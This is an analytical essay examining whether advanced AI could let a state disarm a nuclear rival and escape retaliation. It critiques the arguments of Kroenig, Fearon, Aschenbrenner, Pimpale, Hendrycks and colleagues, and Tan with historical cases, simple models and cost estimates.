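A later chapter by Kroenig, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain their result by arguing that a compellent threat works best if the state making it could seize the disputed object anyway, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. A nuclear weapon is poorly suited to seizing a province, and using one would do the attacker serious political harm even if the victim could not retaliate.

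The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose one nuclear state demands a province from another that has a larger arsenal, the second state refuses, and the first drops the demand. By Kroenig's measure, the state with the larger arsenal has won, while by Sechser and Fuhrmann's, a nuclear state's threat has failed. Nuclear superiority could therefore help states keep what they have without helping them take much from others.

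Both studies also have trouble measuring influence that requires no explicit threat. If a weak state always gives in before a stronger one says anything, there may be no crisis or threat to count, and the data will understate the value of strength. If strong states make threats only in the most difficult disputes, their success rate will make them look less influential than they are.

Kroenig's sample is also small. The 52 pairings count each confrontation once from each side, so the United States facing the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union facing the United States are two pairings. According to South Asian Voices, they come from only 20 separate crises, four of them in South Asia. A result from so few crises can depend on how one or two are judged. Suppose, as an invented example, that the stronger side won 14 of the 20. Coin tosses would produce at least 14 wins about 6 percent of the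 time. If another researcher judged two of those wins to be draws or defeats, leaving 12, the figure would be 25 percent. Historians do disagree about who won several of the real crises.

Higgins, Dezzani Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalyzed Kroenig's data and found that having weapons able to survive an attack mattered more than having more weapons than the other side. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a small data set, where the results depend on the choice of statistical model. Their finding weakens the case for seeking an advantage through a larger arsenal, but not the case for seeking one by using AI to find a rival's hidden weapons. If survivable forces win crises, taking away a rival's survivability should matter a great deal. The 20 crises in the data can't show how much, because none involved a state that had clearly made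 itself safe from a major nuclear rival by technical means.

The blog Duck of Minerva hosted an exchange between the two studies' authors. One of its contributors suspected that most people outside the field would accept whichever side matched their existing beliefs.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Both sides of this dispute cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal, ordered a naval blockade and prepared for an air strike and invasion. After 13 days, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

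During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, according to figures that Robert McNamara often cited later. The United States made a demand, and the Soviet Union met it. In his 1979 testimony, Kissinger counted Cuba among the crises that American strength contained.

But Kennedy also made concessions, publicly pledging not to invade Cuba and secretly promising to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In 1982 McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and four other former Kennedy advisers wrote in Time magazine that nuclear superiority had been insignificant and that America's conventional forces in the Caribbean had been decisive. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues from the historical record that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that nuclear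 dominance was achievable or safe.

Kennedy's caution is good evidence that he did not think he could safely disarm the Soviet Union, but it doesn't show what Khrushchev feared. A president who privately considers an attack hopeless can still benefit if the other leader is less sure. The former advisers also knew the American side of the crisis much better than the Soviet side.

The crisis cannot settle the matter because the United States had almost every advantage. It had more warheads and stronger local forces, and the missiles were about 90 miles from Florida, so Americans may have cared more about them than Soviet leaders did. Any of these advantages could explain why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. American nuclear superiority probably also helped cause the crisis, since putting missiles in Cuba was a quick way for Moscow to narrow the gap.

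The Cuban missile crisis is more useful as an example of how to make a demand that a nuclear power will accept. Kennedy asked Khrushchev to remove particular weapons, not to give up Cuba as an ally or reduce his forces at home. The pledge not to invade Cuba gave Khrushchev something to show for complying and reduced the danger that the island would be attacked once the missiles were gone.

### Wrestling matches and auctions

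James Fearon explains in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues why a stronger state might still lose. He writes that before nuclear weapons, war between major powers was something like a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skillful side could win even if it cared less about the prize. A confrontation between states that can both retaliate is more like an auction. The states bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

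In a simple version of the auction, a state that would lose S by giving way and D in a nuclear war should be willing to bid a risk of war of up to S/D. The table uses invented numbers for a case in which a stronger state tries to overthrow a weaker one's government.

| | Loss from giving way (S) | Loss from nuclear war (D) | Highest risk it would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker state | 60 | 100 | 60% |
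| Stronger state | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Stronger state, if it can prevent half the damage | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Stronger state, if it can prevent 90 percent of the damage | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Halving the damage doubles what the stronger state would bid, but it still loses the auction. If the weaker state stood to lose only 15 by giving way, its limit would be 15 percent, and halving the damage would let the stronger state win. So Kroenig and Fearon could both be right. An advantage in weapons should matter most when the two sides have about equal stakes, and least when one of them is fighting to survive. In the last row, the stronger state is close to immune, and the contest becomes a test of strength again.

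The losing bidder in a real auction keeps its money, but both of these states run whatever risk the bidding has reached. Neither knows the other's limit, so each may keep raising the risk in the belief that the other is about to stop.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it. Yet they have had very little success in making it act against its wishes on issues it cares about. Fearon argues this is because Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any other government cares about removing him.

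That fits the auction model, but North Korea was already resisting American pressure before it tested its first bomb in 2006, helped by its conventional threat to Seoul and China's interest in its survival.

A better test is what North Korea has gained since. Under the model, North Korea should do well when defending its government but badly when demanding something the other side highly values. It has not used its bombs to drive American troops out of South Korea or to make Washington lift its sanctions. This fits both the model and Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing another state to change its behavior.

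If AI enabled the United States to find and destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons, Washington would be willing to accept more risk, though perhaps not much more, because North Korea's conventional weapons would still be aimed at Seoul. The ability would seem to let Washington demand that Kim disarm or give up power, but Kim would have more reason to refuse that demand than any other.

### Limiting damage as a bargaining tool

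A state can try to gain political advantage without fully disarming a rival, by reducing the harm that the rival's retaliation would do. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a long dispute over whether this is worth attempting. Most academic specialists think it is not. They argue that if the United States destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating, and that trying to gain this ability makes both sides less safe. The US government has long taken the other view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a rival believes the United States could limit the damage to that extent, it may find American threats to escalate more credible.

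The dispute is partly about how leaders weigh very large losses. In the auction model, a president who regards losing twenty cities as ten times worse than losing two would accept ten times the risk of war if an improvement cut the loss from twenty to two. A president who, like McGeorge Bundy, saw losing even one city as a catastrophe would accept little more risk than before.

Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter made the best-known case against seeking damage limitation toward China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, a 2016 article in the journal International Security. They expected China's newer, more mobile forces to leave the United States with little ability to limit damage, however hard it tried. They also thought this ability would add little to deterrence, because the United States already had other ways to discourage Chinese attacks on itself and its allies. They weighed this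 small benefit against two drawbacks. Chinese leaders would see the effort as a sign of hostile intentions, and in a war both sides would feel more pressure to use nuclear weapons early.

Better AI mainly affects their technical argument. The CSIS model described earlier, in which fewer than 30 working warheads remain on China's mobile launchers after an American strike in the 2030s, suggests that substantial damage limitation may be more feasible than they expected. But their concern about early use becomes stronger as the ability improves, because China would have more reason to fire before it lost its missiles. An American effort to limit damage could also make China willing to run greater risks, because Beijing would have more to lose by giving way over Taiwan if it came to see the dispute as the first step in a plan to disarm China.

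Partial abilities can also bring gains that don't depend on anyone giving in to a threat. In the later Cold War, the Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines in defended waters near its coast and assigned much of its navy to guard them, partly because American submarines were good at finding them. The ships and submarines on guard were not free to attack convoys in the Atlantic. The United States gained this military advantage from its tracking even though it could not have destroyed the whole Soviet deterrent and made no demand.

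### Proxy wars under intact deterrence

A lead in AI could also bring large gains where nuclear threats are not credible. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars, in which they back opposing sides or fight a rival's partner. The side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. They therefore think a state with a large lead in AI could start such wars with impunity, even with every nuclear arsenal intact. If the United States fell behind, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

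There might then be much more conventional war without much more danger of nuclear war. Strategists call the general idea the stability-instability paradox. When both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they have less reason to avoid smaller fights. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested this with a new data set on nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict.

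Kissinger made a similar argument to the Senate in 1979, linking the loss of American superiority to Soviet boldness in Africa and elsewhere. His examples included Angola, where Cuban troops began arriving in 1975 and eventually numbered 40,000. In his memoirs, however, he also blamed the Vietnam War for making Americans recoil from foreign involvement, and the Watergate scandal for weakening the presidency. Moscow might have acted much the same way if the United States had kept its nuclear lead but still been unwilling to intervene.

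Fearon expects the early users of advanced AI to make some conventional gains of this kind. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favor defenders once several countries have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to accurate fire.

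Goldstein and Salib are probably too confident that superior conventional forces win. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and to the Taliban despite its unquestioned technological dominance. Proxy wars may also grow, because a rival that lost several in a row could begin to regard the next one as vital. The two sides would then try to outbid each other by escalating.

### What remains after a successful strike

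Suppose a disarming strike works and the attacker suffers no retaliation. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the only remaining nuclear power could dictate terms to the world, demanding tribute from other countries under threat of annihilation or annexing large parts of the globe. Annexation would require far more than the strike. A disarmed China would still have 1.4 billion people and one of the world's largest armies. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, observed in the 1990s that forces restoring order among a hostile population often needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China that would be 28 million people, more than 20 times the number on active duty in the US armed forces.

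Extracting tribute would be easier, because the attacker could stay at home. It could make threats at little risk, since nobody could answer them with nuclear weapons. But it would have to keep the defeated country from rebuilding its arsenal, and many of the scientists who knew how to rebuild it would have survived. Preventing this would require intrusive inspections, or further attacks whenever the country turned inspectors away. The defeated government would also have little reason to think that paying once would protect it from further demands.

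The American nuclear monopoly was a small test of how much influence a state gains when no rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded with an airlift, and Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade, though it may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes. But the American arsenal was small, so a state with thousands of weapons and no nuclear rivals might have much more influence.

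AI could also let a state control a country with far fewer soldiers than Quinlivan's ratio implies, if the state had millions of armed drones and software that could monitor the whole population. It would still need local officials, or machines, to collect taxes and keep hospitals and power stations running. It would have to develop those machines in addition to anything it built to find submarines or stop missiles.

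## Arguments that AI would end deterrence, restated

### From locating submarines to complete dominance

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from locating submarines to "complete dominance" in two paragraphs. The table lists his steps in order, with the claim each one supports.

| Step | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Better sensors and analysis could locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines now in service | Disarming capability |
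| Millions or billions of tiny, stealthy drones could find and sabotage a rival's nuclear forces | Disarming capability |
| Better sensors and targeting could improve missile defense, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile | Immunity |
| Science that nobody has thought of yet might do more, such as switching off every nuclear weapon remotely | Disarming capability |
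| The leading state could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties | Immunity |
| A lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance | Usable advantage |

Aschenbrenner hedges the early steps of his argument. He writes that sensors and drones "could" do these things, and that the mass of interceptors would come only "if there is an industrial explosion". A little earlier, he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow it down. He states his conclusions much more firmly, writing that war against a lagging nuclear power "would simply be no contest".

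That confidence is easier to justify for disarming than for immunity. Sensors, drones and science not yet discovered are alternatives, so the leading state needs only one of them to work well enough. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of working, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one did. But unless the attack on the weapons is perfect, immunity has to come from missile defense. Aschenbrenner's evidence for missile defense is the misleading 99 percent interception figure from Iran's 2024 attack on Israel.

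Aschenbrenner bases the larger claim about dominance on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

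The same war is a reason to doubt that such a lead brings immunity. American pilots destroyed many tanks but struggled to find Iraq's mobile missile launchers. One Iraqi missile with a conventional warhead hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, nearly a tenth of all the coalition's dead. If even one missile had carried a nuclear warhead to a large city, the attackers' casualties would have been enormous, however many tanks Iraq had lost.

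Aschenbrenner relies on an industrial explosion to deal with missiles that get through, but its timing doesn't match the lead he describes. He expects growth of tens of percent a year to leave rival economies far behind "within at most a decade". If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first is about 1.6 times as large after two years and about ten times as large after ten. Thousands of interceptors for each of Russia's roughly 500 long-range missiles would mean a million or more interceptors. Weapons factories might grow faster than the rest of the economy, but a lead of a couple of years doesn't guarantee production on that scale. The rival might also begin its own industrial explosion a couple of years later.

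Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems rapidly designed better ones. The leading state would use its first superintelligences for hacking, bioweapons, and small drone swarms that threatened enemy leaders and their families. It would not yet have robot factories or millions of interceptors, so this version of the argument lacks the main reason to think the state could escape retaliation. Hacking or fear would have to stop every surviving missile crew from firing.

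He has less to say about what rivals would believe or whether leaders would order an attack. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He expects China to negotiate because it will know that it can't win. But in a footnote he predicts that lagging states will have a big incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before its advantage becomes permanent. Believing that it can't win could therefore lead Beijing either to sign or to attack. The offer is partly meant to prevent such an attack, but it can do so only if Chinese leaders trust the American promise.

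The argument is much stronger with a longer lead and a more cautious attacker. Suppose a state has superintelligence several years before any rival and first uses it to build factories. It then deploys enough drones and sensors to confirm the position of nearly every enemy weapon, and builds enough interceptors for the few that might escape. If the rival can't copy the AI or change its own forces in that time, the state could probably disarm the rival and keep its own losses low. It would still have to worry about smuggled bombs and other weapons that don't arrive by missile. Whether it gained "complete dominance" would depend on its leaders' willingness to attack and on how much they could control afterward.

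### Whether interceptors could become cheaper than missiles

In a June 2026 article, Pimpale argues that AI could make ordinary military engineering so cheap that a disarming strike becomes affordable. His argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or robot factories. An attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time.

| Requirement | Claim it supports | How AI could help, according to Pimpale |
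|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Disarming capability | AI finds software flaws that could confuse or delay the warning system |
| Locate and destroy submarines | Disarming capability | Cheap radar satellites look for wakes, laser satellites search the top 200 meters of the sea, and underwater drones follow what they find |
| Locate and destroy mobile launchers | Disarming capability | The same radar satellites watch the land |
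| Destroy all silos | Disarming capability | Missiles become faster and more precise |
| Defend against surviving missiles | Immunity | Tens of thousands of interceptors wait in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Willingness | Precise missiles can carry smaller warheads that kill fewer people |

Pimpale separates three of the four claims more clearly than Aschenbrenner does. In the longer essay that preceded the article, Pimpale also divides willingness into readiness to kill civilians and readiness to lose some of one's own. He discusses perceived capability at the end of the article, warning that even before anyone can carry out a disarming strike, fear of AI could lead states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning.

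Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected deterrence because they are too expensive to meet, not because they are physically impossible. He measures the expense with the cost-exchange ratio, a concept from Cold War debates about missile defense. It compares what one side must spend to neutralize an additional weapon with what the other side spent to build it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors loses the arms race. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, building interceptors makes sense.

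That example requires a hundredfold saving, but the article predicts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The defense would still be at a disadvantage, because it needs several interceptors for each target. Current American interceptors have about a 55 percent chance of success, so four would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping one warhead, and would cost $4 million.

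Even the tenfold saving is uncertain. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and producing and launching rockets the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made everything except production and launch free, total costs would fall by half to two thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale has some grounds for expecting large savings in production. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, which AI could do more cheaply.

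The costs of particular weapons can differ widely from the average. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million, an official figure from 2011, to about $3 million. But each interceptor needs a silo costing about $21 million, and AI would do little to make digging and concrete cheaper. With one interceptor per silo, the combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. He therefore suggests housing many interceptors together, with each carrying dozens of small devices that home in on warheads.

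The cost problem is worse for interceptors in orbit, since few are within reach of any one launch. In Pimpale's example, stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors, and stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000. He estimates that, with AI and cheaper rockets, 100,000 interceptors would cost about $10 billion to build and another $10 billion to launch. He compares this with an American defense budget of more than $800 billion a year and concludes that a superpower could afford it.

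That is true of the first ten missiles, but the cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of each missile the rival adds with the cost of stopping it. On these figures, each extra missile fired from the same place would force the leading state to spend another $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the price of the missile in Pimpale's example. A real missile might cost $30 million, and a lower estimate suggests the defense would need only 1,600 interceptors for each one. The leading state would then still pay about ten times as much as its rival, so AI would have made the shield affordable without reversing the ratio.

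The leading state doesn't have to shoot down weapons that it can destroy on the ground. It might need only two accurate warheads to destroy an additional missile in a silo. But the rival chooses what to add, and it has a strong incentive to pick whatever is most expensive to counter, such as more missiles on submarines or more decoys for its trucks. For AI to give the leading state a lasting advantage, the cost-exchange ratio would have to favor it against the rival's cheapest effective response, not just against an average missile.

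Pimpale's longer essay also relies on conditions that are difficult to combine. He considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. He also says that missile defense is "what makes the whole scheme viable", but that the leading state would need three to five years to build it and could hardly keep it secret. Disarming the rival therefore depends on catching it unprepared, but escaping retaliation depends on a defense that would give it years to prepare. Pimpale recognizes that missile defense suits a public buildup better than a secret one. A rival could not keep all its missile trucks on the road for five years, so an attacker might still surprise it on a particular day, but it could permanently keep more submarines at sea.

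Pimpale ends the June article by arguing that nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm a rival without suffering retaliation, would give a state enormous political leverage because it could "credibly threaten to win just about any war". For that leverage to exist, the rival must also know about the ability and believe that the state would start a nuclear war over the issue in dispute. A rival might believe such a threat in a war over Taiwan but not in a quarrel over tariffs. Past crises offer little evidence that nuclear superiority helps a state take things from other states.

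In the longer essay, Pimpale treats this as an open problem. The lagging state can't tell whether the leader would really attack, and the leader has a reason to bluff. The lagging state also has reason to doubt the leader's promises, because the leader could later break any agreement and demand more. Pimpale suggests that the leader deposit something valuable as security, such as recent missile designs or the trained parameters of its AI models, which the lagging state would receive if the leader broke the agreement. This could work, but the leader would have to risk part of its lead to profit from the rest. Pimpale still expects harsh terms for the lagging state, because the leader would bargain from the strength it expected to have later. The lagging state might have to give access to its minerals and markets and surrender its claims in space.

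Making the cost argument depend on speed can repair it. A leading state needs to build its satellites, drones and interceptors before the rival can add many weapons or decoys, even if the cost-exchange ratio later becomes unfavorable. Pimpale himself says that the speed of deployment is decisive. If the leader built them in time against a particular rival, it would have primacy until the rival caught up. It could then obtain concessions that the rival considered less bad than risking an attack, provided the rival trusted it to stop there. This is a substantial advantage, though much less than the power to win almost any war.

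### From a possible superweapon to a monopoly on power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages that an AI-designed "superweapon" might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the state's mercy.

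Examples of the first kind include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues also list weapons that might go further, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, AI that pinpoints every hardened mobile launcher, and a missile defense that stops any retaliatory strike. They also list Edward Geist's fog-of-war machines, but these could just as easily help a defender hide its launchers.

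Each of these weapons would remove only some of a nuclear arsenal's protections. Tracking submarines, for example, would not prevent a rival from launching its silo-based missiles on warning, and tracking mobile launchers would not reveal where its submarines are. Suppose tracking submarines, tracking launchers and building a near-perfect missile defense each had an independent 50 percent chance of success. The chance of achieving at least one would be 87.5 percent, but the chance of achieving all three would be 12.5 percent. A state might not need all three, because a good enough defense could make up for missed launchers. Even so, it is much easier to argue that AI might produce some superweapon than that it would produce a strategic monopoly.

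Hendrycks and colleagues connect the two through the speed of research. They describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so a state that had it could develop more than one new weapon. In their example, an AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies to design the next generation of AI. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. They compare the result to the conquistadors' superiority over the Aztecs. But the Aztecs had no way of striking Spain, and faster AI research doesn't by itself put sensors in the ocean or interceptors in orbit. A strategic monopoly becomes plausible if the lead lasts long enough to build the weapons as well as design them, for the same reason as in the stronger version of Aschenbrenner's argument.

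The phrase "splendid first cyber strike" can lead readers to confuse the two kinds of advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the written version of his Senate testimony, Mitre (2025) limits the phrase to an attack that prevents cyber retaliation. He uses it without that limit in RAND's video of the same material, so a viewer who knew the Cold War meaning of "splendid" could easily think he meant an attack that prevents all retaliation.

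The US nuclear policy review of 2018 left open the option of a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack, including one on American infrastructure or nuclear command systems. A splendid cyber strike therefore counts as subnuclear dominance unless it also disables the target's nuclear forces. Mitre claims only that such a weapon could upset the military balance in key regions, help dangerous weapons spread and speed up the technological race. He also notes that, historically, adopting a new military technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. This is a reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

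The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, the system of sabotage threats described earlier. It doesn't depend on a strategic monopoly being possible. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its AI project to fail if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". A rival could fear that the project will succeed and make its owner dominant, or that the owner will lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either fear could lead to sabotage, even if mistaken.

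A simple inequality shows how little fear might be enough. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability p that the project will end in a disaster costing it L. Sabotage would prevent the disaster with probability s and would cost the rival C, including any reprisals. The rival should attack if:

p × s × L > C

If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 2, as it might be for a deniable cyberattack, the rival should act once it puts the chance of disaster above 4 percent. If C is 40, as it might be for a missile strike on data centers, the threshold rises to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that fear of AI is much more likely to lead to hacking than to bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues also think missile strikes on data centers would probably be unnecessary.

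Governments don't always act on such fears. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but neither President Kennedy nor his successor went ahead. Critics of MAIM, including Delaney, have questioned whether governments would have the foresight to take aggressive measures in time. In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centers. Preparation is therefore likely, but a political leader would still have to decide to use what the hackers had prepared.

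Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM would exist alongside nuclear deterrence rather than replace it, but the two interact. If nuclear retaliation works today, it makes open attacks on data centers riskier. If it would keep working even against a superintelligent opponent, a rival has less reason to fear domination, though it could still fear that someone will lose control of the AI. The case for sabotage is therefore strongest when a government believes that its deterrent works now but will fail later.

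The argument is simpler and easier to defend without the claim that AI would give a state a strategic monopoly. It then says that states will often try to disrupt a rival's AI project if they consider it dangerous and think they can do so with little effort or risk. Evidence about what governments fear can support this claim, but it can't show that AI would let anyone destroy a nuclear arsenal or escape retaliation.

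### A race in which the loser gets nothing

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, which Tan revised in 2026, uses a mathematical model to explain why states might race to build artificial general intelligence even though they think it could destroy them. The prize is worth V. The state that deploys the technology first is the winner, and the loser receives a share S of the prize. With probability π the AI is safe. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The winner also pays a development cost, I. Tan's condition for a nuclear first strike uses the same letters, but in the AI race π is the chance that the AI is safe and D is damage from the AI instead of retaliation. The payoffs are:

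Winner: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Loser: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as winning is worth more than losing. When the two payoffs are set equal, the cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D is no longer in the formula because a state that holds back would suffer just as much if its rival's AI went wrong. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't slow the race. Suppose I is 1, D is 100, π is 0.9 and the loser gets nothing. Each state will deploy once the prize is worth about 1.1, although the winner should expect a net loss from deploying unless the prize is worth at least 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region".

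The race gets worse if each side thinks its own AI is safer. If a state thinks it has a 92 percent chance of building safe AI and its rival has a 90 percent chance, it gains an extra 0.02 × D, or 2, by going first. That is more than the development cost, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. This gain grows with D, so a state that fears a worse catastrophe has more reason to go first.

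This explains well why the shared danger of an AI accident may not restrain anyone, but it is a much weaker argument about nuclear deterrence. Tan assumes that S is close to zero because the winner's AI would dominate the loser in every field, including the military one. This assumes both disarming capability and immunity. Tan's claim that in the AI race, unlike in a nuclear standoff, "there is no credible threat of a second strike" therefore follows directly from the assumption. The model contains no missiles, submarines or defenses, so it can't show whether a lagging state would be able to retaliate.

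In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan says that the logic of mutual assured destruction "dissolves" in the AI race because the first mover's advantage is fatal for the loser. If the loser still had a working nuclear arsenal, the winner's advantage would be less likely to be fatal.

If nuclear retaliation were added to the model, and the winner's attack led to a nuclear war that ruined both states equally, the cost of that war would appear in both payoffs and cancel, just as the AI catastrophe does. But deploying an AI and using it to attack a nuclear power are separate decisions, and Tan combines them. A winner that feared retaliation could deploy its AI, enjoy the economic gains and leave its rival's territory and government alone. The loser would then keep much of what was at stake, so S would be well above zero. The table uses the same numbers as before.

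| Share the loser keeps (S) | Prize at which states deploy | Prize at which the winner breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.5 | No prize is large enough | 24.4 |

The suicide region disappears only when S reaches about 0.48. If a surviving deterrent preserved a quarter of what was at stake, states would wait for a prize twice as large, but they would still race recklessly. If national survival made up most of the stakes, a working deterrent could bring S close to half and remove most of the pressure to race. Tan proposes raising S through a treaty that requires the winner to share its profits. A secure nuclear arsenal might achieve part of that increase without a treaty, since it limits what the winner can take.

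The model therefore supports the claim that states would have a strong reason to race, despite the danger to everyone, if the first to build such an AI could safely disarm the others and all of them knew it. Whether any state could safely disarm the others depends on the sensors, factories and interceptors in Aschenbrenner's and Pimpale's arguments.

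## Arguments that deterrence would survive AI, restated

Writers who expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI also combine claims that need different kinds of evidence. Their technical arguments are mostly about whether a state could disarm its rival and escape retaliation, but their conclusions are often about what leaders would do or how much power a lead in AI would bring. Even if no state could be certain of disarming Russia or China, one might still try, a lead might still bring an advantage, and deterrence might still fail if the lead became large enough.

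### Fearon on disarming and coercion

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon makes the fullest case that deterrence would survive AI. The table lists the main steps in his argument, the claim each one opposes and the condition he attaches to it.

| Step | Claim it opposes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike | Disarming capability | The rival has arranged its forces to survive an attack |
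| A near-perfect missile defense is even harder, and bombs can arrive in other ways | Immunity | The rival is determined enough to use those other ways |
| A premeditated first strike is unlikely | Willingness | The two sides are not already in an intense crisis or a war |
| An AI lead brings limited power to coerce nuclear states | Usable advantage | The matter is important enough to the target |

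Fearon considers the strike and the defense separately, but an attacker would use both. In an earlier example, a 95 percent strike backed by a 90 percent defense did better than a 99 percent strike alone. Fearon's point about testing still applies, since nobody could rehearse the combination. But his doubts about a near-perfect strike and a near-perfect defense don't show that two less effective systems would fail when used together.

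His wording also becomes firmer as the chapter goes on. He first writes that it is "not likely" that AI could produce high confidence in a disarming strike. In the conclusion, he writes that AI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". The "nuclear revolution" is his term for the changes that mutual vulnerability brought to world politics. Aschenbrenner's argument for the opposite view has the same weakness.

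The claim about coercion depends less on the claim about disarming than Fearon's chapter suggests. A threat backed by a reliable disarming strike can still fail, and a bluff or a small demand can succeed without one. Showing that a strike would be unreliable therefore doesn't settle how much leverage a lead in AI would bring.

*Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) supports Fearon's conclusion with the example of Russia. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States struggles to get Russia to do what it wants. This is good evidence that a nuclear state can refuse demands it cares about, but not that greater strength is useless. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves and sent weapons to Ukraine, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though it did not withdraw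 from Ukraine either.

A state that isn't immune to retaliation can still make gains of this kind. Fearon partly accepts this, since he expects early users of advanced AI to make some conventional gains. His argument is strongest against the idea that an AI lead would let a state invade a nuclear power or overthrow its government.

### Capabilities that nobody has thought of

Fearon complains that debates about AI and nuclear weapons can turn into "Calvinball", a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. In his example, someone suggests that AI could hack a rival's nuclear command network, and he replies that the rival could disconnect it from outside networks. The other person then supposes that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network. Fearon says he isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear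 weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems.

His objection is mainly about policy. If writers may assume any ability that the laws of physics allow, they can imagine an infinite number of threats, with no way to protect against them. The only rational response would be to destroy all research that could lead to such abilities, everywhere and by force if necessary. Racing to develop them first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

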